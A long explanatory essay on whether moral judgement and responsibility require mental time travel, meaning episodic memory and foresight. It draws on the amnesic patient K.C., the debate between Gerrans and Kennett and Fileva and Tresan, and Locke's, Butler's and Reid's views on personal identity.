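# Mental time travel and moral agency: whether a moral agent must be able to remember its past and imagine its future, and whether machines can

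## What mental time travel and moral agency are

Mental time travel is the ability to relive past events from one's life in thought and to imagine future ones. It combines episodic memory, which is memory of particular events as one experienced them, with episodic foresight, which is imagining particular events that might happen to oneself and using what one imagines to decide and prepare. Most adults do both many times a day, for example when they replay an argument on the way home or picture tomorrow's interview.

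In *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, the philosophers Gerrans and Kennett (2010) treat memory and imagination as "cognitive prerequisites of agency". They hold that an adequate theory of moral judgement must make mental time travel necessary to such judgement, a requirement they call the diachronicity constraint ("diachronic" means extended over time). If they are right, someone who lost this ability would also lose a good part of moral life. Some people have lost all or most of it, and much of what psychologists know about mental time travel comes from one of them.

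### Patient K.C.

Kent Cochrane, known in the scientific literature as K.C., was 30 and worked at an engineering and manufacturing plant when he crashed his motorcycle near the end of 1981. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) gives his medical history. He regained consciousness after 72 hours, seemed to recognise his mother after about a week, and was later reading and conversing quite well in a rehabilitation hospital. The full damage to his memory became clear only when he went home, six months after the accident. He could retain almost no new information, and he could not recall any event from his earlier life, even when he was taken back to houses he had lived in and schools he had attended.

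Many of his abilities survived, and his IQ was average. He could play the piano and chess, find his way around neighbourhoods he had learned long before, and explain how to change a tyre. When researchers showed him family photographs, he named the people he had known before the accident but could say nothing about what had happened on the occasion in the picture.

The psychologist Endel Tulving had proposed in 1972 that memory for events and memory for facts are different, and K.C. became his most important evidence. Semantic memory, which K.C. largely kept, is memory for facts and meanings without re-experiencing any event. It includes facts about oneself, and *The case of K.C.* (2005) lists knowledge about himself among the things he retained. A woman who knows only from her parents that she broke her arm at the age of two has a semantic memory about her own life, but she cannot re-experience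 the fall. In the same way, K.C. could not re-experience any event from his life.

K.C. had also lost the ability to imagine his future. When Tulving asked him what he might do tomorrow, he could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank", according to the entry on prospection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes a similar case, Clive Wearing. A viral infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. Wearing can still converse, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets what happened seconds ago and cannot imagine his future.

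WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'* reports what the philosopher Carl Craver and his colleagues found when they interviewed K.C. about time. K.C. could put the significant events of his life in order on a timeline, and he knew that the past cannot be changed and that future events eventually become present. But he could not remember particular past experiences or imagine future ones. Craver therefore thinks the many scientists who described K.C. as trapped in a permanent present went too far. The difference between being unable to recall or imagine particular experiences and having no sense of past or future matters for defining mental time travel.

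### Autonoetic awareness, and whether memory and foresight are one ability

Tulving first based his distinction on types of memory test and later on types of awareness, according to an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Recalling a fact comes with what he called noetic awareness, the sense of simply knowing it. Recalling an event comes with autonoetic ("self-knowing") awareness, the sense that the experience is one's own. In memory, as Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll (2024) explain in *Eliminating episodic memory?*, this means that people who remember an event are immediately aware that they are re-experiencing something they experienced before. They therefore claim to know that it happened even when they are unsure exactly where or when. Tulving explained this awareness by proposing that any act of remembering mixes information stored at the time of the event with information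 from the present situation, and that the larger the stored share, the stronger the awareness.

De Brigard argues in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that autonoetic consciousness lacks validity as a construct, and he questions the traditional view that episodic memory requires it. A moral theory that relies specifically on autonoetic awareness is open to the same dispute.

The term "mental time travel" comes from the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis. Building on Tulving's work, they proposed that episodic memory and episodic foresight are a single ability that can be directed at the past or the future. Two lines of evidence support this. K.C., Wearing and other patients with comparable damage to the hippocampus have lost both memory and foresight together. In brain scans of healthy people, remembering the past and imagining the future engage the same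 core network, which includes the hippocampus and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes.

Imagining the future activates some of these regions more than remembering does. A popular explanation, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, is that people imagine the future by combining pieces of remembered events. To picture next week's dinner at a friend's new flat, you combine the friend's face and voice from past evenings with a kitchen you remember from somewhere else. Remembering an actual dinner also takes some assembly, but the pieces have been together before. The hypothesis would also explain why someone without such memories can't picture tomorrow.

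K.C. also could not reconstruct the details of fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well, and other amnesic patients could not imagine a spatially coherent scene even when the task had nothing to do with past or future. Gao and colleagues therefore note that these patients may have lost the ability to produce details and bind them into a scene or story, and that their trouble with time may be one consequence. Memory and foresight would still be linked, but K.C.'s case is less clear-cut than it first appears. His injuries were also widespread. After his death, researchers estimated that he had lost 91% of the volume of his right hippocampus and 83% of his left, relative to healthy people his age, and they found further damage in the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes and the thalamus.

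The success of the one-ability view has also raised the worry that episodic memory may not exist as a separate kind of memory. Tulving originally used the term for a dedicated system with its own store, good at preserving information and poor at making up anything new. Many of his successors describe a general simulator that draws on many sources, generates freely, and runs the same operations whether it produces a memory or a daydream. If this is correct, Andonovski and colleagues point out, "episodic memory" names one of the simulator's products, not a separate system. Rubin (2021) revises the old scheme differently, using three independent dimensions to cover what the episodic–semantic distinction covered.

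Andonovski and colleagues themselves think that conclusion is premature. They cite evidence that the brain does keep discrete traces of single events. They also cite a study of adolescents and young adults in which connectivity within the shared network was strongly related to the quality of remembering but only marginally to imagining the future. The outcome of this dispute matters little for the moral question, because nobody in it denies that people relive their pasts, or that K.C. could not. The two sides disagree about which mechanisms make this reliving possible.

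### The strict sense of mental time travel

In the moral debate, mental time travel means something narrower than thinking about the past and future. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, a critical reply to Gerrans and Kennett, gives it three features. It is active, in that the person creates and explores the experience rather than merely undergoing it. It is experiential, so knowing that something happened, or expecting that it will, is not enough. It is also autobiographical, so the person having the experience must appear in what is remembered or imagined.

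The reply's own example is a diner deciding whether to order the pesto. She calls up the last time she ate it, tastes it again in thought, imagines herself eating it tonight, and decides. That passes on all three counts. Now change one thing at a time:

- Suppose the smell from the kitchen brings back, against her will, the night the pesto made her ill. The memory is vivid and it is hers, but it happens to her. It fails the test of activity, as the flashbacks of post-traumatic stress disorder do.
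- Suppose she deliberately reminds herself that she had the pesto in March and disliked it, and no taste or scene comes with the thought. She is thinking about her own past to good effect, but not experientially. This is as much as K.C. could have managed, and only if somebody had told him about March.
- Suppose she summons up a bowl of green sauce, in full colour, with nobody eating it. The image may well derive from a bowl she once saw, but she is not in it, so it is not autobiographical.

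The middle case would be enough for her to choose dinner, yet it involves no mental time travel in the strict sense. According to the reply, Gerrans and Kennett sometimes blur this distinction by describing mental time travel as the ability to conceive of oneself as extended in time. K.C. could do that, since he had a timeline and knew it was his. An argument that starts from this loose description and ends with a conclusion about people like K.C. therefore switches from one ability to another.

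In a later paper, *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2017) emphasize feeling. They write that mental time travel requires both a factual representation of what might happen and an "affective sampling" of the alternatives, so that a person can "feel the future" and let the feeling inform the choice. They call this process dynamic evaluation. On this account, a diner who pictured herself eating the pesto in perfect detail but felt nothing about it would lack part of what mental time travel requires.

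### Judging, acting, answering and being owed concern

"Moral" covers several different standings, and the case for needing mental time travel is not equally good for all of them.

A moral judgement is a judgement that an act is right, wrong, required or permitted. The act may be someone else's ("he should not have taken the money") or one's own ("I must give it back"). A person might be able to make moral judgements about other people's acts but struggle to make them about their own.

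*Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* quotes a textbook by the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who defines a moral agent as someone who can "guide his or her behavior by means of moral reasoning" and is therefore fit for praise or blame. On a natural reading, a moral agent must be able to make moral judgements and have some capacity to be moved by them. Someone could then make moral judgements without being a moral agent, just as a visitor can master the etiquette of a foreign court without caring about it. Gerrans and Kennett deny this and think that only moral agents make moral judgements. Without that claim, a proof that agency needs mental time travel would not show that moral judgement needs it too.

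A person is morally responsible for a particular act if she is properly open to praise or blame for it. Even a full moral agent isn't responsible for hitting a parked car if her brakes fail through a mechanic's fault. In *Does moral responsibility require mental time travel?*, Marques (2018) deliberately discusses only responsibility, because she considers it a more modest matter than moral agency as others discuss it. Responsibility also raises a problem about time that a single judgement need not raise, since we usually blame people for things they did a while ago. In *Mental time travel, agency, and responsibility*, Kennett and Matthews (2009) hold that responsibility over time depends partly on psychological connections that make self-control possible, and they propose that mental time travel provides some of those connections.

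Being owed moral concern is different from being a moral agent. A newborn baby cannot make moral judgments or be held responsible for anything, but it would be very wrong to hurt one. *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014) discusses a related distinction people draw between agency (forming intentions and acting on them) and experience (having sensations). People readily credit a baby with sensations while recognising that its intentions are limited. This finding concerns what people attribute to others, so it does not settle who deserves moral concern, but it helps explain why "he is not a moral agent" can sound like "he does not matter". K.C.'s amnesia did not reduce the moral concern others owed him, even if it affected his agency.

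### Four strengths of the claim

Even after the terms are defined, the claim that moral agency needs mental time travel can mean at least four things. Each has a counterpart about judgement and another about responsibility. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute another.

The boldest claim is that the need is conceptual, so that mental time travel is part of what it is to be a moral agent, much as being unmarried is part of what it is to be a bachelor. The diachronicity constraint is a claim of this type about moral judgement. A single coherent description of a moral agent without the ability would refute such a claim, and the agent need not be human or even real. Suppose a woman keeps her promises because she knows, as a plain fact, that she made them, but she never relives making one. If that description contains no contradiction, and she still counts as a moral agent,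 the conceptual claim is false. Its defenders have to find a contradiction, and evidence of patients who do badly cannot establish one because, as *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* puts it, "documenting correlations tells us only what is, not what must be".

A more modest claim is that human beings, given how they are built, cannot be moral agents without mental time travel. The imaginary promise-keeper doesn't refute this claim. Only an actual person who has lost mental time travel and remains a moral agent could do that, and such a person would also refute the conceptual claim, since whatever is actual is possible. K.C., whom researchers later tested on moral dilemmas, is the obvious candidate. But evidence from patients is hard to interpret. One who fails may be failing because of damage elsewhere in the brain, and one who succeeds may have kept more of the ability than anyone noticed.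 In their later paper, Gerrans and Kennett make the claim even harder to refute by allowing that both the loss and the resulting harm to agency come in degrees. A patient with half the ability and most of his agency is consistent with that view.

Or perhaps people need mental time travel to become moral agents but can manage without it afterwards. K.C.'s case can't refute this claim, however well he did on any test, because he had 30 years of ordinary life before the crash. Someone who never had the ability and became a moral agent anyway would refute it. Children would also count against it if they had the moral capacity in question before they could relive the past or imagine the future.

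The weakest claim is only that mental time travel helps people judge and behave well. As indirect support, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that encouraging people to imagine future events makes them less impulsive and more willing to wait for a larger reward. This is suggestive at best, because patience about money is not morality. To refute the claim, one would have to show that people judge and behave just as well without mental time travel, or that vivid imagining makes no difference or makes things worse. That is hard to do conclusively, because a small study can miss a small benefit. This claim also has the fewest opponents. Even *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, which rejects the diachronicity constraint outright, grants that mental time travel "undoubtedly" plays an important role in moral judgement.

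## The argument that moral judgement requires mental time travel

People use memory and imagination when they make moral judgements. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, a critical reply by the philosophers Iskra Fileva and Jonathan Tresan, gives the example of Sally, who wonders whether her mother was wrong to keep her away from her father after the divorce. Sally knows some facts about him, such as that he was born in June, but she will probably also remember what it felt like to go hiking with him. The diachronicity constraint, which Gerrans and Kennett defended in the journal *Mind* in 2010, is a much stronger claim. If it is true, any theory that allows a person without mental time travel to make moral judgements is false.

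### The theories under attack

Their targets are theories about what a moral judgement is, and they fall into two families.

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements are founded in feelings. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has a simple version of the view, on which judging that cheating is wrong is the same thing as having a certain negative emotion directed at cheating. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out Prinz's reasoning that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that moral judgements therefore consist of emotions. The last step is questionable, because two things can always occur together without one consisting of the other. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but its sides don't consist of angles. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach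 a moral verdict first and construct the reasoning afterwards. In one experiment, he and Thalia Wheatley used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word. These people then judged admirable characters to be in the wrong when the story about them contained the word.

Externalists hold that a moral judgement is a belief about some fact, and that a person can have the belief without caring about the fact at all. Philippa Foot compared moral requirements to those of etiquette, and Adina Roskies compared them to those of law. I can know that the law forbids parking here and feel no inclination to move the car. Fileva and Tresan also include among the externalists the "Cornell realists", who think moral facts are natural facts about people's welfare.

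Gerrans and Kennett call both kinds of theory synchronic, because everything the theories require for a moral judgement can be present at a single moment. A pang of disgust lasts a second or two, and a belief needs no particular history. Externalists accept that moral judgements are often about the past or the future, but thinking about next year isn't the same as mentally living through it.

Although the two families look very different, Gerrans and Kennett trace both to the idea that the mind has two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow, deliberate and explicit. Moral judgement becomes a gut feeling if theorists class it as a fast process and, Gerrans and Kennett think, a passive representation that motivates nobody if they class it as a slow one. Neither view accommodates a person who makes a plan, remembers making it and carries it out.

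Gerrans and Kennett had been working on this contrast for some time. In *Is cognitive penetrability the mark of the moral?* (2006), they asked whether moral judgements are "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that what a person knows and wants cannot alter them. A visual illusion is impenetrable, for example, because two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them. If moral judgements were always like that, they conceded, simple sentimentalism would be largely right. But they also cited Cordelia Fine's evidence that attention, or a demand for accuracy, can interrupt automatic judgements about people. In *The Rationalist Delusion?* (2016), Kennett and Gerrans described quick emotional verdicts as just one input to moral decisions, which social and rational pressures can then moderate.

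Fileva and Tresan doubt the diagnosis. Someone who believes in the two kinds of process can say that some of these processes motivate on their own, or can admit that the mind contains other processes too. This seems right, so the two-process picture could survive even if Gerrans and Kennett were correct about everything else. But Gerrans and Kennett's main argument doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

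### The five steps

Gerrans and Kennett support the diachronicity constraint partly with evidence about patients, such as E.V.R., a man with frontal brain damage who struggled to make decisions. They also have an argument that needs no patients, which Fileva and Tresan reconstruct as follows:

1. Moral judgements are essentially normative.
2. They can be normative only for moral agents.
3. So moral judgements require moral agents.
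4. Moral agency requires mental time travel.
5. So moral judgements require mental time travel.

"Normative" here means concerned with what someone ought to do or has reason to do, rather than what people actually do. Almost everyone accepts that moral judgements are normative, so the dispute is about the rest of the argument.

For example, Ines promised her brother Marco last month that she would look after his children this Saturday while he sits an exam. A friend has just offered her a ticket to a sold-out concert that day, and she is deciding whether to break the promise. Her judgement "I ought to look after the children" is normative because it is about what she should do, not what she will do (step 1). According to the argument, it would be pointless to address that "ought" to a creature that couldn't act on reasons, and Ines can (step 2). So making the judgement shows that she is a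 moral agent (step 3).

On Gerrans and Kennett's account, people who commit themselves to something give their future selves reasons they would not otherwise have. By promising last month, Ines gave herself a reason to keep her word this Saturday. But the ticket is in front of her now, so she has to bring the promise to mind vividly enough for it to compete. Gerrans and Kennett think she does this through mental time travel. She remembers Marco's relief when she said yes, and she imagines him on Saturday morning with nobody to leave the children with. Without that ability, they argue, she would be at the mercy of whatever she happened to want at the moment, and she would not be an agent in the full sense (step 4). She therefore could not have made the moral judgement (step 5).

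The account draws on Michael Bratman's description of adult human beings as agents who form plans and policies in advance and see themselves as persisting through time (abstract listed in PhilArchive's references for the 2010 paper). Hardt's *Moral Agency* (2017) also finds in it David Velleman's idea that to act for a reason is to do what makes most sense given one's understanding of oneself. Gerrans and Kennett add that, for human beings, this self-understanding is autobiographical. It includes both knowing facts about one's life and experiencing one's past and possible future from the inside.

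According to *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect* (Zarpentine 2016), if the argument works, sentimentalists must either give up the connection between moral judgement and agency or say implausible things about the agency of people with frontal brain damage.

### Whether a judge has to be an agent

The claim that moral judgements require moral agents would refute the synchronic theories even without a premise about mental time travel, because neither a gut feeling nor an idle belief requires agency. Gerrans and Kennett are very confident of this claim and call its denial a "radical doctrine".

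Fileva and Tresan defend the more natural view that a person could make moral judgements without being a moral agent. Their example is someone whose depression or addiction has thoroughly impaired her will. Suppose Ines becomes so depressed that on Saturday she cannot get out of bed, but she lies there thinking she ought to be at Marco's. It would be strange to deny that she really thinks this.

Gerrans and Kennett could answer that the depressed Ines is still a moral agent but can't exercise her agency that day. I think this is a fair answer for most actual depression. It's harder to defend when the impairment is total and permanent, yet the thought "I ought to be at Marco's" doesn't obviously stop being a moral judgement after the first few years.

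A better defence comes from a 2009 paper in which Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that nobody makes real moral judgements without a capacity to reflect on them and endorse them. Haidt and Wheatley's hypnotised participants show why someone might hold this view. Karen Jones, whose argument Gerrans and Kennett discuss, holds that a person who learned that hypnosis fully explained her verdict, but still wouldn't withdraw it, would lack a proper grasp of the moral concepts involved. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a flash of disgust is enough for a moral judgement. But to withdraw her verdict, the participant has to understand that the word caused her reaction and that a word is no reason to condemn anybody. She doesn't have to relive the hypnosis or be good at acting on her conclusions. So even if moral judgement requires reflection, it doesn't follow that it requires agency, let alone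 mental time travel.

According to Fileva and Tresan, the claim really rests on two assumptions from the rationalist tradition in ethics: that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that nothing can be normative for someone who isn't a rational agent. Many philosophers accept both, but the opponents in this dispute don't, and Gerrans and Kennett give no argument that would persuade them. Prinz says that philosophers who want to show that moral norms give everyone robust reasons for action "are embarking on a fool's errand". Michael Slote derives the normativity of morality from empathy instead. Rejecting these views would require arguments against them.

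Fileva and Tresan also think that two ambiguous expressions, "force" and "normative for", make the second assumption seem more plausible than it is. Gerrans and Kennett write that for a demand to be normative for a person is for her to have reasons "whose force is independent of immediate stimulus bound responses". A reason's force can be how much it ought to count or how strongly it motivates. For Ines, the promise may be much the weightier reason even though the concert motivates her more. Reliving the promise might well strengthen her motivation to keep it, but it doesn't change how much the promise ought to count, because she owes Marco the same thing even when she has forgotten it. "Normative for" also has an ordinary sense, in which it is normative for Americans to stand two to four feet from a stranger they are talking to because they regularly do. Promises are normative in this sense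 because they regularly shape people's plans, and perhaps they couldn't do so without some memory of the past, but philosophers arguing about the normativity of morality mean something else.

### Judging oneself and judging others

There is also a gap between the second step and the third. Even if moral judgements can be normative only for moral agents, the person who makes a judgement may not be the person for whom it is normative. When Ines's neighbour thinks "she ought to look after those children", the person with a reason to act is Ines. The judgement could be normative for Ines even if the neighbour were incapable of acting on any reason. To conclude that the one who judges must be an agent, Gerrans and Kennett need to add that a moral judgement is always normative for whoever makes it. This is easy to believe of "I ought to", but "she ought to" needs a further explanation, perhaps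 that in making the judgement the neighbour commits herself to doing the same in Ines's place.

Memory also plays a smaller part in the neighbour's case. She wasn't there when Ines made the promise, so she can't relive it and knows about it only because somebody told her. The same is true of nearly everything people think about Brutus, or about a minister in the newspaper. This doesn't refute the constraint outright, because Gerrans and Kennett say only that a person must *have* the capacity for mental time travel, and the neighbour might have it without using it every time. But if people can make a whole class of judgements without directly using the capacity, it is hard to see why those judgements should depend on it.

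Fileva and Tresan point out that Gerrans and Kennett's evidence concerns only first-personal judgements, those about one's own conduct. Gerrans and Kennett never argue that their patients have trouble judging other people. Fileva and Tresan give this point little weight, because a constraint on first-personal judgements alone would still be important. It would rule out every synchronic theory of what Ines is doing when she thinks about her own Saturday. But they warn against reading too much into any difference between the two kinds of judgement. Decisions about our own lives usually matter more to us, so we want more information and certainty before we make them. We should therefore expect people to find them harder, whatever the state of their memories.

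### Whether planning takes experience or only beliefs

Suppose, then, that the question is only whether Ines could judge and act on *her own* promise without mental time travel. Gerrans and Kennett's argument that she could not is based on planning. They write that a person needs to be able to "transcend the present moment" to make a plan, commit to it and later act on it. *Undoing one's past* (Vicentini de Medeiros, 2018) quotes a passage from their 2010 paper in which they write that a moral agent "needs to be able to conceive herself" as extended in time.

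Few people would disagree with that, but K.C. could conceive of himself in this way even though he had no mental time travel in the strict sense. This is where Fileva and Tresan object to the fourth step. They grant that a planner must be able to think about her own past acts and future options, and must be aware of whether they fit her principles, but they see no reason why those thoughts must be experiences. Kennett later argued that mental time travel is what lets people see an option as consistent or inconsistent with their principles, and Fileva and Tresan give her the same answer.

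Psychologists' classifications suggest that they have a point. Vicentini de Medeiros describes a scheme by Karl Szpunar and colleagues that divides thinking about the future into four activities: simulating an event, predicting it, forming an intention and planning the steps towards a goal. All four draw on semantic as well as episodic memory, so people can plan with facts. Gerrans and Kennett also stress that planning depends on people's ability to call up past and future scenes voluntarily, but people can recall facts voluntarily too.

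A second, hypothetical Ines cannot relive her past or picture her future, but she keeps a diary. Last month she wrote, "Promised Marco I'd have the children on the 14th, he has an exam." From this entry she knows that she made a promise, to whom, and for what day. She also knows that people ought to keep their promises unless something serious comes up, and that a concert isn't serious. This factual knowledge is enough for her to conclude that she ought to go to Marco's, turn down the ticket and set an alarm.

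In other places the diary might not be enough. It leaves out how she said it, and "of course, count on me" is a stronger commitment than "I'll try". It also leaves out whether Marco mentioned that a friend could step in. The other Ines could replay the conversation in her memory, while this one has to ring Marco. That is less convenient, but it shows that the missing details are facts she can learn in other ways.

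The ticket is a bigger difficulty, because it excites her and the diary entry is only a written note. If she has no feeling for how Saturday would go for Marco, she might agree that she ought to help him and then go to the concert anyway, as plenty of people with excellent memories do. This is a serious reason to doubt that she would keep the promise, but not much reason to doubt that she can judge that she should, because in this example she has already made that judgement.

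Ines may also not feel that the promise is hers. She reads "I'd have the children" and knows that she is the "I", but this might affect her about as much as learning that the previous tenant of her flat had made a promise. The difficulty about the ticket concerned strength of feeling. This one seems to go deeper, because treating a commitment as one's own looks like part of agency. But knowing that you made a promise is already different from knowing that a stranger did, even if you don't feel that it's yours. A man told that he had damaged a neighbour's fence while sleepwalking might go round to apologise even though he doesn't remember it, and the apology would still be his to make.

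Vicentini de Medeiros argues that if feeling the future is essential to moral agency, then so is feeling how the past could have gone better, as people do in regret when they imagine having chosen differently. This is psychologically plausible, since regret over the last promise she broke might keep Ines from breaking this one. But the same objection applies, because the second Ines could read in her diary that she once let Marco down, see that she should have acted otherwise and resolve to do better.

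### A conceivable agent

Like the imaginary woman who keeps her promises without ever reliving them, the second Ines only has to be conceivable to threaten the diachronicity constraint, and Fileva and Tresan believe that such agents are conceivable. They mention the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories but pursues a long and violent plan with the help of notes and photographs. His violence doesn't rule him out, since a moral agent need not be morally good. He is an imperfect example because he can still relive his life before the injury, and they acknowledge that such a person's capacity for mental time travel may be severely impaired rather than absent. They also find it odd to deny that the amnesic patient H.M. was a moral agent, however limited his opportunities.

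A description that seems coherent can still hide a contradiction. People can conceive, or think they can, of a largest prime number, for example. Gerrans and Kennett could therefore argue that the description of the second Ines hides a contradiction, but they would need to say where it is. The best candidate is the sense of ownership. They would have to show that the second Ines can't even think "*I* promised" without it. Their published argument relies mainly on the planning difficulties of real patients, which cannot show this.

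### Theories that could simply absorb the constraint

Some forms of sentimentalism could accommodate the constraint even if it were proved. Gerrans and Kennett exempt the "sophisticated" sentimentalists Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn from their argument because both count planning as part of moral judgement. Fileva and Tresan aren't convinced that planning strictly requires mental time travel, but they see no reason why either philosopher couldn't add it to his theory if it does.

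They think the same is true of Haidt, and that Gerrans and Kennett relied on an early and incautious statement of his views. In later work he says that intuitions are a kind of cognition, and he defines moral systems by their function, as interlocking sets of values, norms, practices and institutions that keep selfishness in check and make cooperation possible. A judgement counts as moral because of its place in such a system, much as a shell counts as money because of how people use it. A momentary feeling alone could not meet that condition. If mental time travel proved necessary, Haidt could add it to his already long list of the components of a moral system.

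On their reading, Prinz's theory is synchronic, though he could amend it fairly easily by adding a disposition to relive and anticipate events. He could also keep the theory as it is. Hardt notes that he distinguishes what causes a moral judgement from what the judgement consists of. He can say that memory and foresight often cause the emotions, while the judgement consists of the emotion, just as a kiln is needed to make a clay pot but isn't part of the pot. Hardt doesn't think this answers the objection, because on John McDowell's rival view, a state that reasoning merely triggers is not a judgement at all. She admits that she hasn't proved McDowell's view to be the better one.

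Externalists can't accommodate the constraint, because they say a bare belief is enough for moral judgement, whereas mental time travel is something a person actively does. So the constraint would be a strong argument against Foot and Roskies but a weak one against most sentimentalists. It wouldn't establish the Kantian theory Gerrans and Kennett favour, on which moral judgements are exercises of reason that motivate by their nature.

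### If the claim is only about human beings

Gerrans and Kennett have since put less weight on strict necessity. In *Autonoesis and Moral Agency* (2019), their reply to Fileva and Tresan, they write that they "would be happy to have made a claim about real humans and human nature". They think the real disagreement is about the patients, and about whether enough awareness of oneself through time can remain once the rich experience is gone.

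After this retreat, the second Ines is no longer a counterexample, because she is imaginary. The argument also no longer threatens externalism. Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, already holds that normal human beings need sympathy to recognise how well or badly others are doing, so a person without sympathy would probably be poor at moral reasoning as well as unmoved by it. Fileva and Tresan suggest that externalists could say the same about mental time travel and judgements of one's own conduct, treating the connection as a deep fact about human psychology and not as part of what a moral judgement is.

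Only the fourth step survives, and only as a claim about people. It has also narrowed in another way since 2010. Gerrans and Kennett now say that what matters is the autonoetic sense that an experience is one's own, and that this sense is "subtle and elusive rather than 'rich'". A person with dim and patchy memories might therefore be no worse as an agent. But if all her knowledge of herself is factual, of the sort that somebody else could have about her, they maintain that her agency is compromised, and so is her moral judgement if judgement depends on agency. Their example is an amnesic judge who decides cases correctly but has no sense that her own divorce was her decision. They would say that the second Ines, if she were a real human being, could work out from her diary what she ought to do on Saturday, but that her sense of the promise as *hers* would be too weak for her to count as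 a full moral agent.

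## Memory, planning and responsibility for what one did

Suppose that Ines, whose memory and imagination are normal, goes to the concert after all, and Marco misses his exam. A week later she falls off her bicycle, hits her head and loses her memory of the past two months, including the promise, the ticket and that Saturday. Marco is still furious. Whether he may blame her is a question about responsibility, and agreeing on what a moral judgement is would not settle it.

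### Locke's person and its critics

John Locke thought that such cases depend on memory. In the chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he distinguished the living human being from the person, by which he meant a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times. He held that a person extends only as far back as her consciousness of past actions. He called "person" a forensic term because people use it to attribute actions and to decide who deserves reward or punishment for them. On this view, if the memory is permanently lost, the woman in hospital is the same human being as the woman at the concert but a different person. Blaming her would be like blaming someone for what her twin did. Locke used the same comparison for a Socrates who, when awake, knows nothing of what he thought while asleep.

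On Locke's view, reading about the broken promise in a diary wouldn't make Ines once again the person who broke it, because she would know of it only as she might know of somebody else's broken promise. Locke's consciousness of an action is closer to what Tulving called autonoetic awareness than to semantic memory.

Locke defended the courts' practice of punishing people for things they did when drunk and can't remember, because a judge can't tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting. But he expected that on Judgement Day nobody would have to answer for what they knew nothing of, so he regarded real forgetting as a full excuse.

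Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that Locke's theory is circular. Suppose Ines's friend once walked out on a job without notice, and has told the story so often that Ines now seems to remember doing it herself. She isn't to blame for it. Locke can say that her memory isn't genuine, but a genuine memory of doing something is one that belongs to the person who did it. He has to know who walked out before he can say whose memory is genuine, so he can't use memory to explain who walked out. Some twentieth-century philosophers answered that a genuine memory is one that the original experience caused in the right way. This definition doesn't mention whose experience it was, so it may remove the circle. Seeming to remember an act still doesn't make a person guilty of it, and people have sincerely confessed to crimes that others committed.

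In 1785 Thomas Reid gave a counterexample to Locke's theory. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, and when he captures an enemy standard he still remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy. That is a contradiction, because if A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C.

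The usual repair requires only a chain of overlapping memories. The general then counts as the same person as the boy because the officer connects them. But this also makes the general answerable for robbing an orchard he can't remember robbing, so forgetting is no longer an excuse. Ines is in the same position. She remembers last spring, as did the woman who went to the concert, and that overlap is enough to connect them.

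K.C. is a harder case. After his motorcycle accident, he couldn't relive a single event from his life, so no chain of episodic memories connected him to the person he was before it. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that he had become a different person. If psychological connections make someone the same person over time, they must include things K.C. kept, such as his knowledge of facts about himself and his skill at the piano.

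Even if Locke were right about persons, Marco might still have a claim on Ines. In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo considers what would follow if each agent lasted only a few seconds, and argues that people would still have to answer for most of their past. He models this on the way people already answer for each other. A president may have to apologise for a war that an earlier president started, and parents for a window their child broke. Sebo also imagines twins who both drive home drunk one night, though only one of them hits a child. Their family can't blame the other twin for the death, but they can criticise him for being disposed to do the same thing.

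Similarly, Ines might owe Marco an apology and some help before the resit. If she is still someone who drops people for a better offer, he may criticise her for that. But Sebo grants that only the one who did an act is directly responsible for it in the narrow sense. Owing an apology is also very different from deserving punishment.

### Self-control at the time of the act

Kennett and Matthews focus on what a person was capable of when she acted, whereas Locke focused on what she remembers when others come to blame her. In their 2009 chapter they argue that many people with dissociative disorders, forms of amnesia or frontal brain damage have an impaired capacity for mental time travel, and so for the self-control it supports. On their view, this reduces these people's agency and autonomy to a corresponding degree. It also reduces their capacity for *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that most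 serious crimes require, which typically means that the accused intended the harm, knew it would follow or knowingly risked it.

A man who knows that he gets violent when he drinks might resolve on Monday to stay at home on Friday. If by Friday he can't recall that resolution or imagine Saturday morning in a police cell, he has only his desire to drink to guide him when someone invites him out. He may know that hitting people is wrong, but he can't arrange his life so that he doesn't do it. On Kennett and Matthews's view, he therefore isn't fully responsible.

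This is more convincing for some crimes than for others. A burglar who watches a house for two weeks needs a plan that holds together over time. A man who punches a stranger at a bar intends the punch at that moment, and losing memory or foresight doesn't make it unintended. Reckless driving falls somewhere between. The driver has to be aware of a risk, but someone with K.C.'s amnesia could well know the general fact that cars kill pedestrians. How much such patients lose is a factual question, and Craver and his colleagues studied part of it by testing the patients' moral judgement.

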